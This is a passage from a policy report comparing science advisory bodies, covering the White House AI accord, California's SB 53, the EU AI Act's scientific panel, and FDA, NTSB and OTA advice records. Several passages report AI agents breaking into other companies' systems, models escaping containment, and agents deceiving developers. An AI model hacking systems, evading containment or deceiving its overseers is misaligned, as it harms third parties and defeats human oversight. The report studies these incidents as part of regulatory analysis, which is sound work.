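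Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some legislators want to write the centre's role into law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of large technology companies at the White House, and they signed a voluntary safety agreement. He called it "morally binding", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The companies promised to strengthen internal monitoring and to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had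 broken into other companies' systems.

The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep these promises. The Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Britain's voluntary scheme for nanotechnology failed mainly because most companies never took part. Low participation is less likely here, since the accord covers a few famous companies that made their promises in public. The greater danger is that a company will hire an auditor but show it very little, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

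### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk report

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, its charter gives it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will treat industry as the main manager of those risks and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Yeni Şafak reports that it will also examine what Congress might do.

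The task force first met on 15 October. It commissioned a report from the President's Council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also planned a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches and other failures. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

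The council has not yet reported. On 8 November the White House said only that the president had commissioned the report. If the force's 120 days run from its first meeting, they end around 12 February 2027, but the White House can extend them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires the council to meet in public, so the public may learn more from its report than the testing centre can now disclose.

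Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. This choice is open to criticism because Sacks co-chairs the council that will write the report and takes part in the force that requested it. He also helped to make the administration's AI policy, which the report may need to assess. His stake in the policy does not make the findings wrong, and he knows the subject and the officials who would have to act. But the National Academies would try to balance such a member with others who held different views, and would send the draft to outside reviewers. The White House has not announced comparable safeguards.

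The administration defends this approach mainly by pointing to competition with China. Clayton argued that "the risk of not being first is high", and that a country in the lead can deal with AI's dangers better than one that has fallen behind. Trump has rejected new regulation as a handicap and called warnings about AI a "hoax". Bessent regards the most severe warnings as alarmist and thinks the laboratories must take responsibility for solutions, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

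Clayton's argument has some force, because American officials would have much less influence over the most capable models if foreign companies built them. But it applies only to rules that slow developers down, and a government can publish its test results without delaying anyone. The weakness in Bessent's position is that developers, though they understand their models best, also have the most to lose from bad news about them, so an adviser who tests the models independently is useful.

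### California asks for a report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, turned to academics after he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the models down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom agreed that the matter was urgent, but wanted rules based on evidence that could change with the technology, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

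When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people for advice: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described their task as helping the state to develop "workable guardrails". They had no statutory mandate and no power to inspect models or question companies, so they and about twenty colleagues worked from published research and the companies' own disclosures.

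Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. The report neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It started from the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" and recommended writing rules that would produce the missing evidence.

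The group drew on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research into smoking, and oil companies, which knew more about climate change than they told the public. In both cases, the firms that best understood the product controlled much of the evidence about its dangers. AI developers have a similar advantage. In a 2024 index of 14 developers, the average score was 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The group therefore recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose more and outside testers, whistleblowers and accident reports provide a check on what they disclose.

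Some respondents thought the comparison with the tobacco industry was unfair because AI companies already publish safety plans and let outsiders test their models. The group replied that it did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison is still useful for showing that a company can have reasons to hide what it knows, and that a government relying on voluntary disclosure may not find out until much later.

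### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the report came out, he added many of its recommendations to the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls "large". The table compares the report with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

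| What the group recommended | What SB 53 requires | Where the law falls short of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose risks, safeguards and security practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | It covers only catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Developers disclose tests they ran before release | Large developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Little, though developers may remove trade secrets and security details |
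| Independent outsiders assess risks, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | No compulsory audits and no protection for researchers |
| Whistleblower protection, with possible cover for contractors and for dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger, whether or not it breaks a law | The new protections cover only employees who handle safety risks, and no contractors |
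| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Little |
| Thresholds that do not depend on computing power alone and that officials can update | A computing threshold for all duties and a revenue threshold for the heavier ones | Officials can only recommend changes |
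| Developers disclose where their data comes from and how people use their models | No such duty | An earlier state law covers training data, but not use |

Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches of the disclosure and reporting duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

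Compulsory auditing was the most important omission from the final bill. The bill still contained an audit requirement when an Assembly committee considered it on 16 July. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that nobody understands the technology better than its developers and that auditing would become a "cottage industry" without making anyone safer. Bommasani and colleagues had already answered the first point, arguing that developers alone cannot foresee all the ways a new technology might do harm and that the public needs assessments from people with no commercial ties to the developer. The requirement was later removed, most likely because of industry opposition.

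One year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, AI companies accepted independent auditors in the White House accord. No federal law makes them keep that promise, but SB 53 might. It penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a company that writes outside audits into its framework has to carry them out. The company can later remove that commitment if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

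The thresholds match the advice less closely than they first appear to. Bommasani and colleagues thought computing power might serve as a first filter, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. They were also wary of ordinary measures of company size, because small firms can build powerful models. The legislature used computing power alone for the basic duties and added revenue, a measure of size, for the heavier ones. This spares start-ups much of the paperwork, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the heavier duties.

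An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the thresholds by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology instead reviews the thresholds every year and makes recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in would count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The group had advised a narrow definition to stop trivial reports from burying serious ones, but it had also wanted officials to review the definition and widen it as they learned more. The annual review that SB 53 requires covers the thresholds but not this definition.

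### How far the group caused the law

SB 53's supporters presented the bill as putting the group's recommendations into law. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the July amendments would "codify" them. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill "enacts" them. Both had an obvious reason to say so, since Newsom had commissioned the report and the bill needed his signature.

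The text of the law is better evidence. One of the legislature's findings repeats the group's fourth principle word for word. The law also directs the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know that a threshold covers it, how simple the threshold is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria closely match the three practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues set out for thresholds. Such a specific match is hard to explain unless the drafters used the report. Nothing comparable links the British academies' nanotechnology report to the European laws that followed it.

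The expert group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's findings repeat that sentence but omit third-party evaluations, which the law does not require. Another finding warns of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, a list the group had taken from the International AI Safety Report.

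The timing also seems to support a large effect. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill, with no reporting or audit requirements. The bill also proposed a public computing centre for researchers. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none on 28 May, about three weeks before the final report. The rules on safety frameworks and incidents were added in July.

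But this comparison exaggerates the group's effect, because Wiener was waiting for the report. He told the July hearing that he had made this clear earlier in the year, so he may have left those subjects out of the first version on purpose. He had also proposed compulsory safety protocols in SB 1047, before the group existed, and leading companies had already promised to publish safety plans. Without the group, California would probably still have passed some law on AI whistleblowers in 2025, and Wiener would probably have tried again to regulate safety plans.

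The group's main contribution was probably to settle which of these ideas the governor would accept. The veto had shown that a majority in the legislature was not enough. At the July hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, urged Wiener to study the governor's message so that Newsom could support the new bill. Wiener agreed that the administration had to be "on board". The group, which included an opponent of SB 1047, favoured disclosure over state safety standards in its report. This gave legislators a version Newsom could sign without appearing to reverse himself. He later called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

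Legislators used the report in two of the ways that Weiss described. They took specific provisions from it, which is direct use, and they cited its authors' prestige to win support for a bill that many of them already wanted, which is political use. The report's influence was still real, but the political use shows how much that influence depended on Newsom, since nobody would have had to respond to the report if he had lost interest.

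The comparison with Washington supports the same conclusion. The federal testing centre had skilled staff and early access to models, while the Californian group had neither a laboratory nor any confidential information. But the group had the advantage of answering a question from an official who had to decide whether to sign a bill and had said publicly that he wanted evidence first. Its subject was also easier, because advice on what companies should disclose threatens them less than advice to withhold a particular model.

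Congress could still undo much of SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. A draft federal AI bill that circulated in 2026 contained a clause overriding state laws, but too few Democrats supported it for the bill to advance.

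## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a panel of independent experts who can send the regulator a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a particular AI model. The regulator must then decide within two weeks whether to act. This gives the panel a firmer position than the American testing centre, whose findings on AI models no official was legally required to consider.

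That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The strictest rules cover models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that comes from high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model equally capable or influential.

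### Tasks and powers

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) summarises the panel's tasks under Article 68 of the Act. The panel warns the AI Office of risks, helps to develop tests of what models can do, and advises on which models to classify as posing a systemic risk. National authorities that police AI products can ask for its help. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

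Members can start work on these tasks themselves or at the AI Office's request. An alert differs from the panel's other advice because the AI Office has to decide whether to act on it. The European Commission's official text of *Article 90* requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, which suits a warning meant only to start an inquiry.

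The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, currently 31 of 60. If at least a third of the members (20 of 60) support the request, the panel can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a company under Article 91 of the Act. The panel can't demand them itself, unlike the Three Mile Island commission.

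### One alert from suspicion to consequence

Suppose a company releases a model in the EU after training it with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Some panel members try the public version and find that it can break into the software that controls water pumps with little human help. They suspect that both grounds for an alert apply, because the risk is concrete and the model seems as capable as others above the threshold.

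Members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI may want to know whether a company tested a model for a particular ability before release. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a given task, can request the company's documents, and the Commission's side appoints the rapporteurs. The rapporteur needs the support of 20 members and must show that the panel cannot do its task without the documents and is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. It may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but must give the panel its reasons. Even if the Commission obtains the documents, the AI Office can withhold them from the panel because of a foreseeable security risk.

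Even if a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two other contributors may read the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed to pass an alert would have to vote without seeing them.

The members could instead rely on their own tests, since an alert may use information the panel has gathered itself. The alert must give a contact at the company and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission cannot stop the panel from voting for an alert. But the AI Office can ask for more information afterwards, and the two-week period does not begin until the office has a complete alert.

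The AI Office then either starts to use its powers or closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must explain a refusal to request documents. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and a recital cannot turn that into a duty.

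If the AI Office decides to go ahead, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission. The Commission has four main options and can stop after any of them.

| Option | What it would mean for the company | Where the Commission has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | It must supply them by a deadline or risk a fine | It may find the answers satisfactory and go no further |
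| Designate the model as posing a systemic risk | It must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | It may decide that the model is less capable than the panel thinks |
| Evaluate the model | It must give the evaluators access | It must consult the Board first, and may decide that an evaluation is unnecessary |
| Require measures | It must reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model | It may choose a mild measure or none |

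In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission may request access to the model's source code, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, and can fine a company that refuses. The Act allows evaluations to investigate the risks of models already classed as posing systemic risk, or to check a company's compliance when its documents are insufficient. So in this example, the Commission would probably designate the model first. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.

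The Commission could take most of these steps without an alert, so the benefit of an alert is the deadline it sets for a decision. That deadline is less useful if the public does not know about the decision. The regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material, but this requirement does not mention alerts. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss them for breaking it. The AI Office could therefore close an alert with little public pressure to explain why.

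The regulation also gives members a financial reason to wait for instructions, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also helps to run the panel, because it provides the secretariat together with the Commission's research service.

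### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and Nicolas Moës of Belgium for these posts.

The regulation calls for one to three experts from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from these countries.

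Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, argued in a personal capacity that these quotas would dilute the panel's expertise (*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, 2025). He reported that the member states had insisted on the quotas, which they could do because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He wrote that earlier EU expert groups had been full of generalists, with mixed results. He wanted the Commission to use the exception in the rules and choose people who had tested such models from outside the companies that developed them.

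The membership list on the European Commission's website shows that the quotas restricted the choice of members. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and Liechtenstein is the only eligible country without one. Forty-nine members are nationals of the quota countries, one more than the minimum, so the Commission filled all but one of the places open to other nationals. The other eleven members include Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's panel.

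But the list also includes the kind of specialist Zenner wanted, and some of them fill national places. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is one of three Swedes. Marius Hobbhahn, a German, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The quotas apply to nationality rather than residence, which made them easier to fill because experts who had moved abroad still counted. Two of the three Italians work at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The third, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, is best known for research on how information and misinformation spread online. Manipulation is one of the risks the panel plans to study, though he is not the specialist in advanced models that Zenner had in mind.

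Zenner's fear was therefore exaggerated, but not baseless. A list of names cannot show whether the Commission turned down stronger candidates to meet the national quotas, and the Commission has not published the reserve list of suitable applicants. The quotas could matter most in a vote on an alert. A majority of all members must agree, and a member who knows little about the model has the same vote as one who has tested it.

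Under the panel's conflict-of-interest rules, no member may work for an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that others might reasonably see as compromising, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules allow past employment at an AI provider, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The ten-year rule that POGO proposed for the American academies would have excluded some of the few independent experts who have worked at a leading AI laboratory.

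Outside evaluators are a harder case because they depend on companies for access, a concern Wijk and his co-authors acknowledged when they wrote about OpenAI. That dependence can exist without a contract, so the ban on contracts may not cover it. The secretariat has to manage such conflicts when it helps assign members to tasks.

Members have more protection from dismissal than the scientists who advise EPA on air pollution. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality, but does not list unwelcome advice as a ground. But the Commission can decline to renew a member's term after two years.

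### The first six months

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later told TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models had been asked about safety. About twenty others were asked about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* instead puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone.

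The safety questions covered how companies protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The Commission has not credited the panel with any part in these first requests, and it did not need the panel's support to send them.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

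OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. More questions followed on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

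The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after the October meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests about these incidents. The AI Office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether any had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. This is the panel's clearest known contribution to enforcement, though a modest one, because the Commission was already investigating and has not identified which questions came from the panel. But the companies risk a fine if they answer those questions falsely, and the UN panel had no such means of getting answers.

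The members met in person for the first time on 23 November, nearly six months after their appointment. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

As of early December 2026, no opinion or qualified alert from the panel is public. The panel may still have issued one, since the regulation does not expressly require alerts to be published and lets the Commission withhold sensitive opinions. The panel also had little need to issue an alert about the summer's incidents, because the AI Office was pursuing them anyway. The power to issue alerts would be more useful if the AI Office were reluctant to act.

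That could happen if American pressure grows. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and an investigation could add to the tension. An alert from the panel during such tension would oblige the AI Office to make a decision, but the panel could not stop it from deciding to wait.

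The Act may also not cover the models that worry the panel most. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. The models that attacked other companies in the summer were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this interpretation. If judges reject it, the panel could still warn the AI Office about a dangerous model inside a laboratory, but the AI Office might have no power to act until the company released it.

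## What the cases show about when governments follow advice

The table compares the eight cases. The American AI case takes two rows because Washington and California treated their advisers so differently.

| Case | Legal force of the advice | Access to information | Publication | What the government did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None | Members did the research themselves | Yes | NIH turned the advice into conditions on its grants | The decision |
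| Nanotechnology in Britain | None | Whatever companies volunteered | Yes | Accepted much, but refused the research centre and relied on voluntary reporting | Mostly the debate |
| Reactor safety | None until 1957, then duties to consult and publish | Applicants' plans | Through a disclosure in 1956; by law from 1957 | Issued the Fermi permit despite the committee's doubts; later required better emergency cooling | Some decisions |
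| Air pollution | Duties to consult and to explain departures | Published research and EPA's drafts | Yes | Departed from the advice on particles and ozone | The particle limit, after a court ruling |
| Yucca Mountain | Binding | Published and government research | Yes | Rejected the longer period in 2001 and adopted it in 2008 | The standard, after a court ruling |
| International AI reports | None | Public evidence and company disclosures | Yes | Discussed them at summits | The debate |
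| Frontier AI: Washington | None | Tests of models, by agreement with developers | Stopped in June 2026 | Restricted Anthropic's models without explaining what part the tests played | Unknown |
| Frontier AI: California | None | Public evidence only | Yes | Passed SB 53 | The decision |
| EU scientific panel on AI | An alert obliges the AI Office to decide whether to act | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | Opinions, but not necessarily alerts | Put some of the panel's questions to companies | Too early to say |

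In these cases, the legal force of advice was a poor guide to whether governments followed it. NIH and California acted quickly on nonbinding advice, while EPA disregarded binding advice on Yucca Mountain until a court intervened. Because the cases are few and were chosen for their different legal arrangements, they can only suggest what makes advice effective.

### Conditions that recur

A willing sponsor helped most when the sponsor also controlled what the advice was about. Fredrickson ran the agency that paid for recombinant DNA research, and Newsom could sign or veto a bill. Lord Sainsbury, who commissioned the British nanotechnology report, was a willing sponsor too, but research councils and other departments held most of the money the academies wanted to redirect.

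Judges made EPA reconsider the particle limit and the Yucca Mountain standard because Congress had given them a test to apply, but the unions that challenged the Fermi permit had no such test. Litigation was also slow. EPA took six years to replace its rejected particle limit with a stricter one and seven to replace its first Yucca Mountain standard. By comparison, NIH issued its guidelines within two years of the 1974 letter.

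The threat of legislation was effective mainly when people expected to be regulated. American biologists faced a series of bills in Congress, and California's legislature had already passed a stricter AI bill than the one Newsom eventually signed. British companies had little reason to take the threat of compulsory nanomaterial reporting seriously, because the government kept promising to consider it later.

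Agreement among experts was more useful for defending government decisions than for getting advice adopted. Despite such agreement, the ozone panel did not get the health limit it wanted, and Britain's academies did not promptly get money for safety research. But agreement helped EPA defend the ozone limit against Mississippi's challenge, and it made it easier for the Cambridge city council to let recombinant DNA research resume.

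The parts of the advice that people followed, such as better reactor pumps and AI disclosure, were usually less burdensome than the parts they put off or dropped, which complicates all of these comparisons. A sponsor or a court may get credit for advice that people followed because it was easy. The NIH guidelines are the best evidence against this explanation, since they halted some experiments that scientists were eager to do.

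The cases show no clear link between advisers' access to information and whether governments follow their advice. The federal testing centre had far more access than California's group but less visible effect. However, the two had different jobs, and the published evidence that was enough for advice on disclosure is not enough to judge whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

### How often agencies follow their advisers

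Case studies cannot show how agencies treat advice in routine decisions. Some American bodies have given enough advice for researchers to count how often agencies followed it.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2010 and 2021. They compared each vote with what the agency had done by 30 November 2022. The FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare (88%). The agency approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that its advisers supported (97%) and 20 of the 60 that they opposed (33%).

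Earlier studies found more disagreement. One, cited by Daval and colleagues, found that the FDA went against 28% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that it went against 22% of votes from 2008 to 2015. In their study, the FDA was usually more cautious than its advisers when they disagreed, whereas Daval's group found it more willing to approve.

The length of follow-up probably explains much of this reversal. Zhang's group looked only at the first year after each vote. One year after the votes in Daval's sample, the FDA had not yet approved 22 new drugs that its advisers supported, and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022 the figures were 5 and 20, so the agency looks stricter than its advisers after one year and more lenient several years later. The length of follow-up explains less of the gap between the overall rates of disagreement,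 because the rate for new drugs in Daval's sample was only 14% after one year. The two studies also covered different periods.

When the FDA approves a drug long after its advisers voted against it, it is not always rejecting their advice. Among drugs approved after a negative vote, the median delay was 700 days, and new trial results might have resolved the advisers' objections by then. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the trials its advisers had wanted to see finished first.

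The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It issues safety recommendations but cannot order anyone to carry them out. Between 1967 and January 2007 it made more than 12,100 recommendations, and regulators, companies and others had carried out 82% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). The board's own *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. This small variation suggests that each figure covers all recommendations since 1967, not just that year's. If so, a year in which recipients refused most recommendations would barely change the figure.

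The NTSB itself decides whether a response is acceptable. Under its published definitions, it may close a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's reply indicates that suitable action is complete. This usually takes several years, and 989 recommendations were still open in January 2007. If the 82% covers only closed recommendations, recipients had carried out about 75% of all recommendations by then.

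Even 75% is high for nonbinding advice, but the board has unusual advantages. It can subpoena evidence, and it often gives advice after an accident that has shocked the public. Many of its recommendations are also for one specific change, such as clearer terrain on pilots' charts. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the board must also give Congress a yearly list of the recommendations to the secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with both sides' explanations.

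The energy secretary has a stricter duty to respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to advise on safety at the plants that make and dismantle nuclear weapons. The secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, normally within 45 days. If the secretary rejects one and the board reaffirms it, the secretary must make a final decision and send Congress the reasons. After accepting a recommendation, the secretary must produce a plan for carrying it out.

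Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, but counting acceptances can overstate the board's success because prompt action has not always followed. In 1994 the board urged the Department of Energy to stabilise plutonium and other hazardous materials left over when weapons production stopped. The secretary accepted the recommendation within months, but the department fell so far behind on the work that the board issued another in 2000, urging it to speed up.

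The board has also had to defend its access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted what the board could see and which facilities it could oversee. Congress amended the board's statute the following year to confirm its access.

### Why acceptance rates can mislead

An official may accept advice that matches an existing plan. The invented example below shows how a high acceptance rate can hide this.

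| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions it put to its advisers | 100 | 40 |
| Advice matched the agency's plan, and it followed the advice | 80 | 10 |
| Advice differed from the plan, and it followed the advice | 5 | 15 |
| Advice differed from the plan, and it rejected the advice | 15 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 62.5% |
| Decisions the advice changed | 5 | 15 |

Agency A's advisers changed a third as many decisions as Agency B's, although Agency A looks more receptive. When advice conflicted with the agency's plan, Agency A followed it a quarter of the time and Agency B half the time. If Agency A asked only about the 80 easy decisions, its acceptance rate would rise to 100%, but its advisers would not change any decisions.

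The FDA has been consulting its advisers less often, with 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from more than half to 6%, according to an earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues. In 2021 the agency authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without reconvening the committee that had declined to endorse it a few months earlier. Because the committee did not vote again, a comparison of FDA decisions with committee votes would not count this as a departure from advice.

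*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, interprets the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The decline could also have more innocent explanations. Meetings are expensive to prepare, and the FDA may rely more on its own reviewers or save its committees for difficult drugs. Saving committees for difficult drugs should have produced more disagreement over time, but Daval's group found a fairly steady rate.

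Advisers may also recommend only what they expect the government to accept, which would raise their acceptance rate. The reactor safety committee never sent its 1966 letter on core melting, so a count of its rejected recommendations would omit that letter. The defence nuclear board issued about half of its formal recommendations in its first five years and later relied more on letters, which do not oblige the secretary to accept or reject anything.

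Acceptance rates can also understate advisers' influence. Consolidated Edison abandoned its reactor in Queens before the safety committee issued a report, so acceptance rates don't capture the committee's probable influence on that decision. An agency may likewise drop a weak proposal because it knows its advisers will object.

The best evidence that advice had influence is therefore a record of what officials intended before they had to follow it. EPA left such a record for Yucca Mountain when it first adopted the shorter period, and Strauss left one when he announced the Fermi groundbreaking before the commissioners had decided on the permit. These records are rare because officials have good reason not to commit themselves before hearing from their advisers.

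### The Office of Technology Assessment

An advisory body can remain in law after Congress stops funding it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members their own source of advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office and could subpoena witnesses. Its staff wrote about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, usually with help from panels of outside experts. These studies normally set out several policies and their likely consequences rather than recommending one.

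Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut the legislature's own spending before other budgets. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that Congress could get similar advice from bodies such as the National Academies. Some conservatives also thought the office favoured the Democrats, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Its defenders answered that careful studies take time, and that one good report could save far more than the office cost.

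Congress ended the funding and the office closed in September 1995. The Technology Assessment Act is still law, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it, but attempts to do so have failed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office expanded its own technology assessment work, and it now does some of what the closed office did.

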